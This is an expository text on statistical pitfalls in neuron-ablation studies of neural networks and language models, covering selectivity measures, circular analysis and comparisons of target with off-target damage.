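Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, calculated both scores for a network small enough to inspect unit by unit. The network had 20 units in its first hidden layer and classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy.

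| Unit removed | Overall drop | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 12 | 44.5 points | More than 80 points lost on each of 1, 4, 7 and 9, and around 30 on 6 and 8 |
| Unit 3 | 25.4 points | 5.7 points *gained* on 5 |
| Unit 19 | 11.6 points | Loss mostly on 1 |

A researcher who scored only fives would conclude that the network was better off without unit 3. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had sacrificed a few fives to get many other digits right. Alternatively, the damaged network may just answer "5" too often. Class accuracy counts only the images that belong to the class, so this would raise the score on fives even if the network recognised them no better. The balanced test that Bau and colleagues used is less vulnerable to this problem because it also penalises false alarms.

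Gains of this kind are common. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, ablating 26 neurons associated with classical music and jazz improved the model's recognition of country and pop.

Unit 19 looks the most specialised of the three, and here the effect is visible in the overall score. With ten classes of roughly equal size, losing one class completely lowers the overall score by about 10 points, compared with 0.27 points when there are 365. The same arithmetic applies to two of the three networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, since MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each. Dilution could shrink the effect of a perfectly specialised unit about tenfold in those networks, much less than in the scene classifier, so it probably isn't the whole explanation of their result.

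Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offer another explanation. Early layers detect general patterns that all later layers depend on, so their neurons are unselective, but removing them lowers accuracy a lot. Later layers contain selective neurons that often duplicate one another, so removing one has less effect. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points respectively. Two neurons in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four the rank correlation between selectivity and lost accuracy is −0.6, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

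Amjad and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they ablated growing sets of neurons in fully connected networks. When they pooled all layers, selectivity was a poor predictor of damage, even to the overall score. Within individual layers, selectivity was generally a useful predictor, at least in networks with the common ReLU activation function. Pooling doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no positive relationship in the CIFAR-10 network. Batch normalisation may explain the difference, since Morcos and colleagues generally used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that used it.

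### Whether a network needs selective units

Morcos returned to the question with a different method in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). Leavitt and Morcos argue that single-unit ablation cannot settle whether selectivity is useful, because it removes a unit from a network that learned all its other weights with that unit in place. The damage shows what that network relies on, but not whether a network trained without selective units would have done just as well. Redundancy between units is a further problem. Meyes and colleagues had seen signs of this in their digit network, where removing certain pairs of units together did more damage than the sum of removing each one separately.

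Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{training loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

The mean is the class-selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

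| Network and images | Mean selectivity divided by | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | about 3 | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | About −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. On Tiny ImageNet, a strong reward reduced accuracy from about 52% to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether penalising selectivity had merely moved it from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew.

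A classifier can therefore do without most of its class selectivity, at least by the end of training, but it may need it early on. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) applied the same penalty to the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy fell if the penalty applied from the start of training, but hardly at all if it began after the first pass through the training images. When they ablated units in the finished network, removing the most selective units from those layers lowered overall accuracy less than removing random ones, while in the last block of layers it lowered accuracy more.

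The retraining experiments don't contradict the class-level ablations, because they answer a different question. Someone could perhaps train an AlexNet that recognises youth hostels without a bed unit. The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues actually had still lost 23 points on youth hostels when they removed its bed unit. Their own experiments suggest how much depends on training. When they trained a version with dropout in conv5, a technique that switches off random units during training (here half of them at each step), the largest class drops shrank greatly, at a cost of 2 points in overall accuracy. A claim that some unit is specialised is therefore a claim about one trained network. (The accuracies of the retrained networks are also overall accuracies, which can hide losses on single classes.)

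### What "important" meant

Little disagreement remained about the measurements. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a single unit hardly changes overall accuracy, and that removing a selective unit lowers it less than removing other units does. They described the two sets of results as compatible, which they must be, because the drop in overall accuracy is an average of the drops for each class.

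The disagreement was over the word "important". Morcos and colleagues used it for units whose removal damages performance on the whole task, which makes the bed unit close to worthless. Zhou and colleagues also used it for units whose removal badly damages performance on some class, and the bed unit is one of many in its layer that fit this description. Both uses are reasonable. The problem was advising against studying selective units because they are unimportant overall. People usually study such a unit to learn how the network handles one kind of input, and an overall score provides very little information about that.

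The largest class drop can also mislead as evidence of specialisation, because it doesn't show how many other classes are affected. Removing unit 12 from the digit network causes a largest class drop of more than 80 points, but it also seriously reduces accuracy on six of the ten digits. The bed unit looks specialised because removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 19 points on two classes and only about 0.1 on the other 363. This contrast somewhat overstates the unit's specialisation, because Zhou and colleagues singled out the two classes after seeing which ones had lost accuracy.

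Later in 2020, the critics of selectivity proposed a test that avoids this problem. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give an example of what they consider a strong hypothesis. If single selective neurons matter, ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images that contain round objects, and ablating more selective neurons should lower it more. The test measures the damage on the relevant images, much as Zhou and colleagues had done, but the researcher has to specify those images before running the ablation.

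## Choosing the examples that count as the target

The target drop depends on which examples the researcher counts as the target. Leavitt and Morcos asked researchers to decide this before running the ablation. A researcher can choose examples by task label (such as "Chinese" or "algebra"), by type of token (such as rare words), by where the neurons are most active, or, after the ablation, by where it did the most damage. Choosing by damage is circular and can make almost any group of neurons look specialised. The other three methods are safer, but they can lead a researcher to give a real effect the wrong name.

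### When a label stands for something else

Examples that share a label usually share other features too. Chinese and English sentences differ in script as well as language, so comparing them can't show whether Mistral-7B's Chinese neurons are specialised for the Chinese language or only for Chinese characters.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated language from script by romanising text, which means rewriting it in Latin letters while keeping the words and their order. They took the same sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, and used a standard transliteration program to romanise those not already in Latin script. Where a romanisation used accents or similar marks, they made one version with the marks and one without.

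They then searched for language neurons in each version separately. They measured how often each neuron's activation was above zero in each language, and kept the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in a few languages. If these neurons respond to language rather than script, romanised Hindi should produce much the same list as Hindi in its usual script, Devanagari. Verma and colleagues compared lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 neurons that share 40 have a similarity of 40/160, or 0.25.

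The similarity between the native-script and romanised lists was typically below 0.3. The romanised lists also had almost nothing in common with the English ones, so the models weren't simply processing romanised text as English. Even removing the accents changed the lists a good deal. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed them much less, and for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the similarity often stayed above 0.7. Script also had this effect in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which translate romanised text fairly well, so poor comprehension can't be the only cause.

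Many neurons that researchers would have labelled "Hindi" therefore seem to follow Devanagari. (The lists can't rule out neurons for Hindi itself. A neuron that responds to Hindi in both scripts could miss the 1% cut if more selective neurons fill the list.)

Verma and colleagues also ablated neurons by replacing their activations on Hindi text with their averages on English text. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to neurons found only with native-script Hindi multiplied perplexity by 7.7. For neurons found with both scripts, the factor was 1.06, though there were probably fewer of these, which may explain part of the gap. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the native-only neurons lowered perplexity to 0.31 of its original value. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the model switching to English, which is easier for it to predict.

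These ablations used ordinary Hindi and English text, so they don't directly test whether the neurons serve a language or a script. A test could add Marathi, another language written in Devanagari, and romanised Hindi:

| If the neurons serve | Hindi in Devanagari | Marathi in Devanagari | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Large drop | Small drop | Large drop |
| Devanagari | Large drop | Large drop | Small drop |

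The same approach works for other labels. The researcher lists the other features that the target examples share. For each one, the researcher then looks for examples that have the label but not the feature, and examples that have the feature but not the label.

### Rare words as a target

A token type is a label for single tokens, such as "rare". Three studies from 2025 looked for neurons that help language models predict rare tokens. All three used GPT-2 and Pythia models and a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text. They ablated the neurons of the last feed-forward block one at a time by setting each to its average activation. However, they did not use the same definition of "rare".

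*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses as targets tokens that are below the 50th percentile of frequency and are correctly spelled English words. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) removes the very rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, and then keeps those below the 15th percentile. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) splits tokens at the 50th percentile in the main text, but its appendix defines rare tokens as those with fewer than 100 occurrences in a large corpus and common ones as those with more than 10,000. The two definitions produce different groups because the appendix leaves out tokens with between 100 and 10,000 occurrences.

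Each study ranked neurons by their influence on rare tokens. A few at the top had more influence than the smooth curve through the middle of the ranking would predict, and the researchers called them "rare-token neurons". In *Distributed Specialization*, they made up about 1% of the block. That study and Liu's also ranked neurons by their influence on common tokens and found no such group. *Emergent Specialization* does not include this comparison.

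All three measured influence as the average *absolute* change in loss, which ignores whether the model got better or worse. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.3 nats on half of the rare tokens and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half. The average absolute change is 0.3, but the average signed change is zero, so ablation doesn't make the model worse at predicting rare tokens overall. *Emergent Specialization* divides its rare-token neurons into some that boost rare tokens and some that suppress them. Ablating a suppressing neuron should improve the model's predictions of rare tokens, so that neuron is not specialised for them in the sense used here.

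Loss is also more sensitive on tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If an ablation lowers the logit of the correct token by 0.5, the loss rises by only 0.06 nats when that token had a probability of 0.9, but by 0.50 nats when its probability was 0.001. A neuron with the same effect on the correct token's logit in both cases would therefore seem about eight times as influential on the unlikely token. This alone wouldn't create a separate group at the top of the ranking, because it would increase the measured influence of nearly all neurons, but it makes a larger effect on rare tokens weak evidence of specialisation.

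None of the three studies describes using separate tokens to select the neurons and to test them. Some neurons at the top of any ranking are there partly by luck, and luck matters more in a small sample. In *Distributed Specialization* the rare tokens were probably a much smaller sample than the common ones. Liu used an even split to avoid that imbalance and still found the extra group, so sample size probably isn't the whole explanation. But Liu describes the findings as correlational. A stronger test would rank the neurons on half of the rare tokens, ablate the top group together, and compare the signed change in loss on the other half with the change on common tokens that were equally hard for the model to predict.

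### Where the neurons are most active

In an image classifier, most of a typical neuron's effect was on inputs other than those that activated it most. This matters for choosing target examples because the most activating inputs seem a natural choice, as researchers often use them to work out what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated the channels (feature maps) of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on each of 50,000 test images. They combined the changes in accuracy and loss into one number per image, then added up the absolute values.

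| Images that activated the channel most | Share of its total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 100 images had about eight times their proportionate share of the effect. But a popular method of the time described a neuron using only those images, which left out more than 98% of its effect. High activations mattered more in the last block of layers, where the top 10% of images accounted for 39% of the effect.

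Images that activate a channel moderately can also differ in kind from those that activate it most. One channel in the last block was most active on snow and skiing, and moderately active on dog-like animals. If a researcher used only its top images as the target, the dog-like animals would count as off-target, and any drop in performance on them after ablation would look like general damage.

Using absolute values probably makes the effect look more spread out than it is, because thousands of tiny changes that affect no answer still add to the total. These figures also come from a single image model. In language models with gated feed-forward blocks, choosing the examples with the highest activations leaves out those with strongly negative activations. For example, the target set for the Gemma neuron for singular and plural subjects would contain only plurals.

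Choosing examples by a neuron's activity also partly determines the result. If the researcher ablates the neuron by setting it to zero, nothing changes on tokens where it was already zero, and the largest changes tend to come where it was most active. Even a neuron picked at random would therefore look selective for its own top examples. A larger drop in performance on those examples shows only that the neuron has an effect when it is active. To find out whether it serves some function, the researcher has to describe what the top examples have in common and then test the neuron on new examples that fit the description, whether or not they activate it.

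### Where the ablation hurts most

Some researchers ablate first and then look for the subset of examples on which performance dropped most. Zhou and colleagues' largest class drop was this kind of score. The method is good for generating hypotheses, but it overestimates the drop on average.

Suppose an ablation has no selective effect at all. On every kind of example it turns 6% of the answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, so the true drop is 2 points everywhere. The differences on single examples then have a standard deviation of about 32 points, and the measured drop on a subset of 100 examples has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the researcher searches $K$ such subsets, the worst of them will show an average drop of about

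$$D + m_K\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $D$ is the true drop, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, $n$ the number of examples in each subset, and $m_K$ the average maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Subsets searched | $m_K$ | Average drop on the worst subset | Average drop on new examples of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 points | 2.0 points |
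| 50 | 2.25 | 9.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 2.75 | 10.7 points | 2.0 points |

With 50 subsets, the researcher could report that the ablation lowers the score by 9 points on one kind of example and by about 2 on the rest. An ordinary significance test of that contrast, uncorrected for the search over subsets, would typically give a p-value of about 0.02. The neurons would look specialised although they affect every kind of example equally. Small subsets are especially likely to show the largest drop, because a subset of 25 examples has a standard error of 6.3 points, twice that of a subset of 100.

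*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this mistake "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to test it. Its example uses brain scans of people who looked at pictures while doing one of two tasks. The researchers used all the data to pick out the small regions of the scan (voxels) that differed between conditions. They then trained a simple classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified the task with more than 90% accuracy, but accuracy was about as high when they ran the same analysis on random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance, both for the random numbers and for the task in the real scans. The classifier could still tell what kind of picture people had seen, but with about 75% accuracy instead of over 90%.

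Dividing the data into training and test halves did not protect this analysis, because the selection had already used both. A researcher running an ablation study would make the same mistake by finding the worst-hit subset on all the examples and then splitting that subset in two. The researcher has to split the examples first, search one half, and score only the chosen subset on the other. Chance variation in the first half then does not affect the score on the second, so the average drop returns to 2 points, as in the last column of the table. Pairs built from one template, or questions about one passage, should stay in the same half so that the two halves are independent.

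Held-out examples also reveal real effects. Suppose the ablation truly lowers accuracy on one of the 50 subsets by 12 points, turning 14% of its answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. A search using 100 examples per subset would pick that subset about three times in four, and the held-out half would then show a drop of about 12 points. When the search picked another subset, the held-out half would show a drop of about 2 points.

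A researcher without enough data to split can correct the p-value for the number of subsets searched. Multiplying 0.02 by 50 gives 1, so the invented finding would no longer be significant. This correction prevents a false claim of significance, but the estimate of the drop is still inflated.

The mistake was common in brain imaging even though statisticians knew about it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 studies published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. They did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant.

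### Choosing the models afterwards

A researcher can fix the target examples in advance and still choose which models to count after seeing the results. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used tests from neuroscience to look for units that serve reasoning and units that serve theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Their units are entries of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. They ablated 1% of these entries in each of ten models, or 1,310 in Llama-3.1-8B.

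To find reasoning units, they compared activations on 100 hard sums, with numbers from 100 to 200, and 100 easy ones, with numbers from 1 to 20. They then tested the models on 4,914 questions from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, here with four possible answers each. They predicted that ablating reasoning units would do more harm on harder questions, and reported seeing this clearly in three models. Their full results give these drops in accuracy, in points:

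| Model | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | −2.8 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 4.4 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 14.0 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 4.6 |

Even these three models don't fit the prediction well. Phi-3.5-Mini's score fell most on the easiest questions, and Gemma shows no clear trend. Llama-2-13B comes closest, but it scored only 25.4% on level 1 before the ablation, which is about what guessing would give, so its score there could hardly fall further. In all three models, though, the selected units mattered more than random ones. Averaged over the levels, ablating the selected units lowered the score by 3.8 to 8.2 points, while ablating random units lowered it by at most 1.2.

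Across all ten models, ablating the selected units did 0.8 points more harm than ablating random units on level 1 and 1.5 points more on level 5. The difference of 0.7 points has a standard error of about 0.9, so there is no good evidence that this extra harm grows with difficulty.

The theory-of-mind results are stronger. AlKhamissi and colleagues found the units by comparing 10 stories about a person with a false belief and 10 about an outdated photograph or map. They tested the models on ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object. In 231 of the questions, a character was absent during the move and so has a false belief about where the object is, while in the other 389 the character saw the move. If the units serve theory of mind, ablating them should reduce accuracy more on the false-belief questions. The table gives accuracy for six of the ten models.

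| Model | False belief: intact / selected / random | True belief: intact / selected / random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% / 64.5% / 76.6% | 75.3% / 75.3% / 68.5% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8% / 62.8% / 72.9% | 65.6% / 66.1% / 63.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6% / 49.4% / 59.9% | 68.4% / 69.9% / 58.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2% / 64.1% / 69.6% | 65.8% / 62.0% / 68.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7% / 17.8% / 17.8% | 86.4% / 98.5% / 96.9% |
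| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8% / 77.1% / 46.9% | 59.4% / 56.6% / 60.1% |

Llama-3.1, Gemma, Llama-2-13B and Mistral fit the prediction. Ablating the selected units lowered the false-belief score by far the most in Phi-3.5-Mini, but ablating random units lowered it by exactly as much. The model's true-belief score also rose, which suggests that after ablation it mostly named the object's real location. That answer is right when the character saw the object move and wrong otherwise, so the drop probably reflects a change in how the model answers more than a lost ability to reason about beliefs.

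In the four models that fit, ablating the selected units lowered the false-belief score by an average of 9.6 points more than ablating random units did. Across all ten models, the average difference was 2.9 points. Much of the drop from 9.6 to 2.9 comes from Qwen2.5-3B, where ablating random units did enormous damage. Without that model, the average over the other nine is 6.6 points.

Picking models by their results inflates the effect in the same way as picking subsets. Suppose the selected units were no more important than random ones in any of the ten models, and the measured difference varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The three models with the largest differences would average about 3.2 points. AlKhamissi and colleagues give significance levels for averages over three chosen models for reasoning and four for theory of mind, but these levels are valid only if the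 models were chosen without regard to their results.

The results for the four theory-of-mind models have some further support. When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 2% of units, the false-belief scores of all four models were again lower than with random units ablated, by 10 to 26 points. But this is only a partial replication, because the questions were the same and the top 2% of units includes the top 1%. A proper replication would require naming the four models in advance and testing them on new stories. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent across models, and say that a single benchmark for each ability is not a comprehensive test.

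### Examples that the model first got right

If the target set includes only examples that the model answered correctly before the ablation, the score on it can only stay the same or fall. Examples that were already wrong can't show a loss, but they can show a gain, and leaving them out removes gains that would have offset some of the losses.

This can make an ablation look selective when it is not. In the invented case below, the ablation changes as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, on both kinds of example.

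| | Hard target examples | Easy off-target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the ablation | 50% | 95% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 8% | 1% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 8% | 1% |
| Drop on all examples | 0 points | 0 points |
| Drop on examples that were first right | 16 points | 1.1 points |

The filter creates a 15-point difference where there was none. Performance falls more on the hard examples because the model was close to undecided on many of them, so a small disturbance was enough to change its answer.

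*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar fault in recordings of real neurons. In its example, a treatment has no overall effect on how strongly the neurons fire, so the researchers group the neurons by their activity before treatment. The neurons that started low then appear to increase, but some of them were low only by chance and would have risen without any treatment. Similarly, some of a model's right answers are lucky and can easily become wrong after an ablation.

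The simplest remedy is to score every example and report losses and gains separately. To test only what the model can do, a researcher could choose questions it gets right in one wording, then score it on a different wording before and after the ablation. The intact model will get some of the reworded questions wrong, so the ablation could still produce gains.

If the filter has to stay, applying it to a random ablation too gives some idea of how much loss the filter alone creates. Shilov and colleagues, for example, tracked the probability of the word the intact model ranked first, which almost any disturbance will tend to lower. But their random ablation barely changed that probability, so the choice of word can explain very little of the effect of ablating their six vowel neurons.

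## Comparing damage on the target with damage elsewhere

A large drop on well-chosen target examples can still come from damage to the whole model, as it did for the invented group B. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), a model's language abilities depend on one another, so disrupting a few critical neurons can damage many abilities at once. A test of specialisation therefore has to compare the target drop with the off-target drop, and its result can depend on how the researcher compares them.

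### A target drop with nothing to compare it with

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* describes a search for grammar neurons in Llama-3-8B. The researchers used unfinished sentences whose next word was almost certain to be a particular part of speech. To check this, they had another language model complete each sentence ten times and kept only the sentences where all ten completions agreed with the original.

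In each layer, the researchers looked for neurons that often ranked in the top 5% by estimated contribution to the prediction. They kept those that ranked there more often for some parts of speech than for others, which left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. They switched these off and counted how often the model's predicted word changed to a different part of speech.

| Part of speech | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
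|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But the only ablation score in the main text is how often the model's predictions change part of speech, so we can't tell whether the neurons are specialised for grammar. If ablation had made the model produce nonsense, its predictions would also have changed part of speech often.

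Ablating these neurons could plausibly cause general damage because of how the researchers selected them. They started with neurons that contribute a lot to predicting the next word, whatever it is. They later filtered these with a chi-squared test on 2,400 sentences, which neurons with only modest preferences can pass. For example, a neuron that ranked in the top 5% for 90% of nouns, 78% of verbs and 84% of adjectives and adverbs would pass (p = 0.04), although it matters for most words of every kind.

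The random control doesn't settle the question, since most random neurons contribute little to anything. A better control would be another group of neurons whose ablation raises overall loss by the same amount. If ablating that group changed the part of speech much less often, the case for grammar neurons would be stronger. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) suggests this control for a similar problem. It reports that ablating a shared core of the model made it worse at predicting human brain activity but also raised perplexity enormously, so the cause may have been general damage.

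### Differences and ratios

The selectivity contrast is the target drop minus the off-target drop. In the invented test of 1,000 minimal pairs, ablating group A lowered accuracy by 30 points on agreement and 1 point on everything else, a contrast of 29. Ablating group B lowered it by 30 points on agreement and 31 on everything else, a contrast of −1. Some researchers instead divide the target drop by the off-target drop, which gives a ratio of 30 for group A and 0.97 for group B.

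The two measures agree about groups A and B, but they can rank real groups differently. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer, then ablated those neurons while the model did each of the other 45 tasks. The table gives the drops in accuracy, averaged over six models.

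| Domain in which they found the neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Contrast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% | about 20 | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% | 29.0 | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% | 5.9 | 4.0 |

The language neurons are about four times as selective as the formal-reasoning neurons when selectivity is measured as the ratio of damage on the target to damage elsewhere. The formal-reasoning neurons, however, have the largest difference between the two. The neurons for physical and social reasoning have almost the same ratio, but the difference is twice as large for physical reasoning.

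A ratio is useful for comparing ablations of different strengths. If ablating twice as many neurons doubled both drops, the ratio would stay the same while the contrast doubled. But the ratio ignores the size of the effect, so drops of 0.4 and 0.01 points give the same ratio as drops of 20 and 0.5. It also becomes unstable when the off-target drop is close to zero. Suppose the target drop is 20 points:

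| Measured off-target drop | Contrast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 19.9 | 200 |
| 0 | 20 | undefined |
| −0.1 | 20.1 | −200 |

Sampling error alone could move a result between most of these rows. If the ablation turns 1% of off-target answers from right to wrong and 0.5% from wrong to right, the true drop in accuracy is 0.5 percentage points. With 1,000 off-target examples, the measured drop has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so every row except the first is within two standard errors of the true drop.

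Large differences between ratios may therefore mean very little. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that, across ten ambiguous words, ablating neurons that respond to one sense was between 5 and 72 times as targeted as ablating neurons that don't distinguish the senses. In one example, the ablation raised perplexity on sentences about financial banks and left it unchanged on sentences about river banks. That is very selective, but a ratio is least reliable when the damage elsewhere is close to zero. Reporting the damage both on the target and elsewhere lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

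### Damage matrices

A study with several neuron groups can show all its results in a damage matrix, with one row for each group and one column for each kind of example. If the rows and columns are in the same order, the target drops are on the diagonal and the off-target drops are in the other cells. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* presents its changes in perplexity this way. The four-domain averages that Armstrong and colleagues reported for Llama-3.2-3B summarise similar comparisons.

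The simplest summary is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells. But the off-diagonal mean, like an overall score, can hide severe damage to one kind of example.

The mean also depends on how many tasks each domain contains. Han and colleagues have 2,070 cells outside the diagonal, and treat a cell as within-domain if the neurons and the test come from the same domain. The average drop was 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them, but the four within-domain drops in the table above average only 19.1% if each domain counts equally. A domain with 20 tasks contributes 380 within-domain cells, compared with 20 for a domain with 5 tasks. Formal reasoning is the only domain with a drop above 25.9%, so it must account for at least nearly half of the within-domain cells.

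A row shows how ablating one group of neurons affects each test, and its largest drop may be on the test that is easiest to disrupt. A column shows how ablating each group affects one test, and its largest drop may come from a group that does more harm on every test. Good evidence of specialisation therefore appears in both comparisons. Han and colleagues report that, in all four domains, ablating a domain's neurons harmed performance on its own tasks more than on other tasks, and more than ablating other domains' neurons harmed performance on those same tasks.

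### LangSpec-F1

Le and Li combine the size of the target drop and its selectivity in one score, LangSpec-F1. Let $\Delta$ be the drop on the target language, $M$ the largest drop on any other language and $S$ the intact model's score on the target language. Gains count as drops of zero. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + M} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta}{S}$$

LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it simplifies to

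$$\text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2\Delta}{\Delta + M + S}$$

Using the largest off-target drop prevents an average from hiding severe damage to one language. But damage that isn't selective can also raise the score. If three languages start with equal scores and an ablation reduces them all to zero, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and LangSpec-F1 is 0.67.

This matters for the scores in Le and Li's study. Their intact model, Llama-2-7B, got 45.8% on an English exam (MMLU), 34.7% on a Chinese exam (C-Eval) and 37.2% on a Vietnamese reading test (Belebele). All three tests have four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. With English as the target, an ablation that reduced the model to guessing in every language would get a LangSpec-F1 of 0.53, which is higher than any Le and Li report for these tests (their highest is 0.47).

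### Re-reading the CRANE results

Le and Li's method, CRANE, selects neurons by their contribution to the model's output. It works backwards from the output, dividing the credit for a prediction among the neurons of each layer. Le and Li then keep the neurons whose credit, measured across many texts, has high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others. Kurtosis is high when a neuron contributes about the same on most texts and far more, or far less, on a few.

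They compared CRANE with LAPE, an earlier method that selects neurons by how likely they are to be active in each language, and with equal numbers of random neurons. These are the drops in accuracy, in points:

| Method and target language | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese reading | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.078 |
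| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.475 |
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.000 |
| Random, for English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.127 |
| Random, for Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.153 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.060 |

CRANE is clearly better than LAPE at finding neurons the model needs for these tests. Ablating LAPE's neurons never lowered a score by more than 1.2 points, and in all nine comparisons it did less harm than ablating the matching random neurons. This result may not apply to every score, since ablating the neurons that Armstrong and colleagues chose for being active on Chinese greatly raised loss on Chinese text.

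The evidence that CRANE's neurons are specialised is weaker. Ablating the English neurons lowered the English score by 11.0 points and the Vietnamese score by 9.1, which looks slightly selective for English. But the intact model was 20.8 points above chance in English and only 12.2 in Vietnamese. As a share of that margin, the English neurons did more harm to Vietnamese:

| CRANE neurons for | English margin lost | Chinese margin lost | Vietnamese margin lost |
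|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| Chinese | 10% | 16% | 31% |
| Vietnamese | 51% | 67% | 122% |

(The last figure is above 100% because the ablated model scored 22.3%, slightly below chance.)

The share of the margin is easy to interpret if the model either can answer a question or guesses among four options. On that assumption, the intact model could answer 27.7% of the English questions and 16.3% of the Vietnamese ones without guessing. Ablating the English neurons reduced these figures to 13.1% and 4.1%, a loss of about half in English and three quarters in Vietnamese.

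In every row, English lost the smallest share and Vietnamese the largest. This is the pattern to expect if the Vietnamese test is easy to disrupt, whichever neurons the researcher ablates. The tests differ in type as well as language, since two are exams and the third is a reading test. Belebele exists in all three languages, so using it throughout would have removed that difference.

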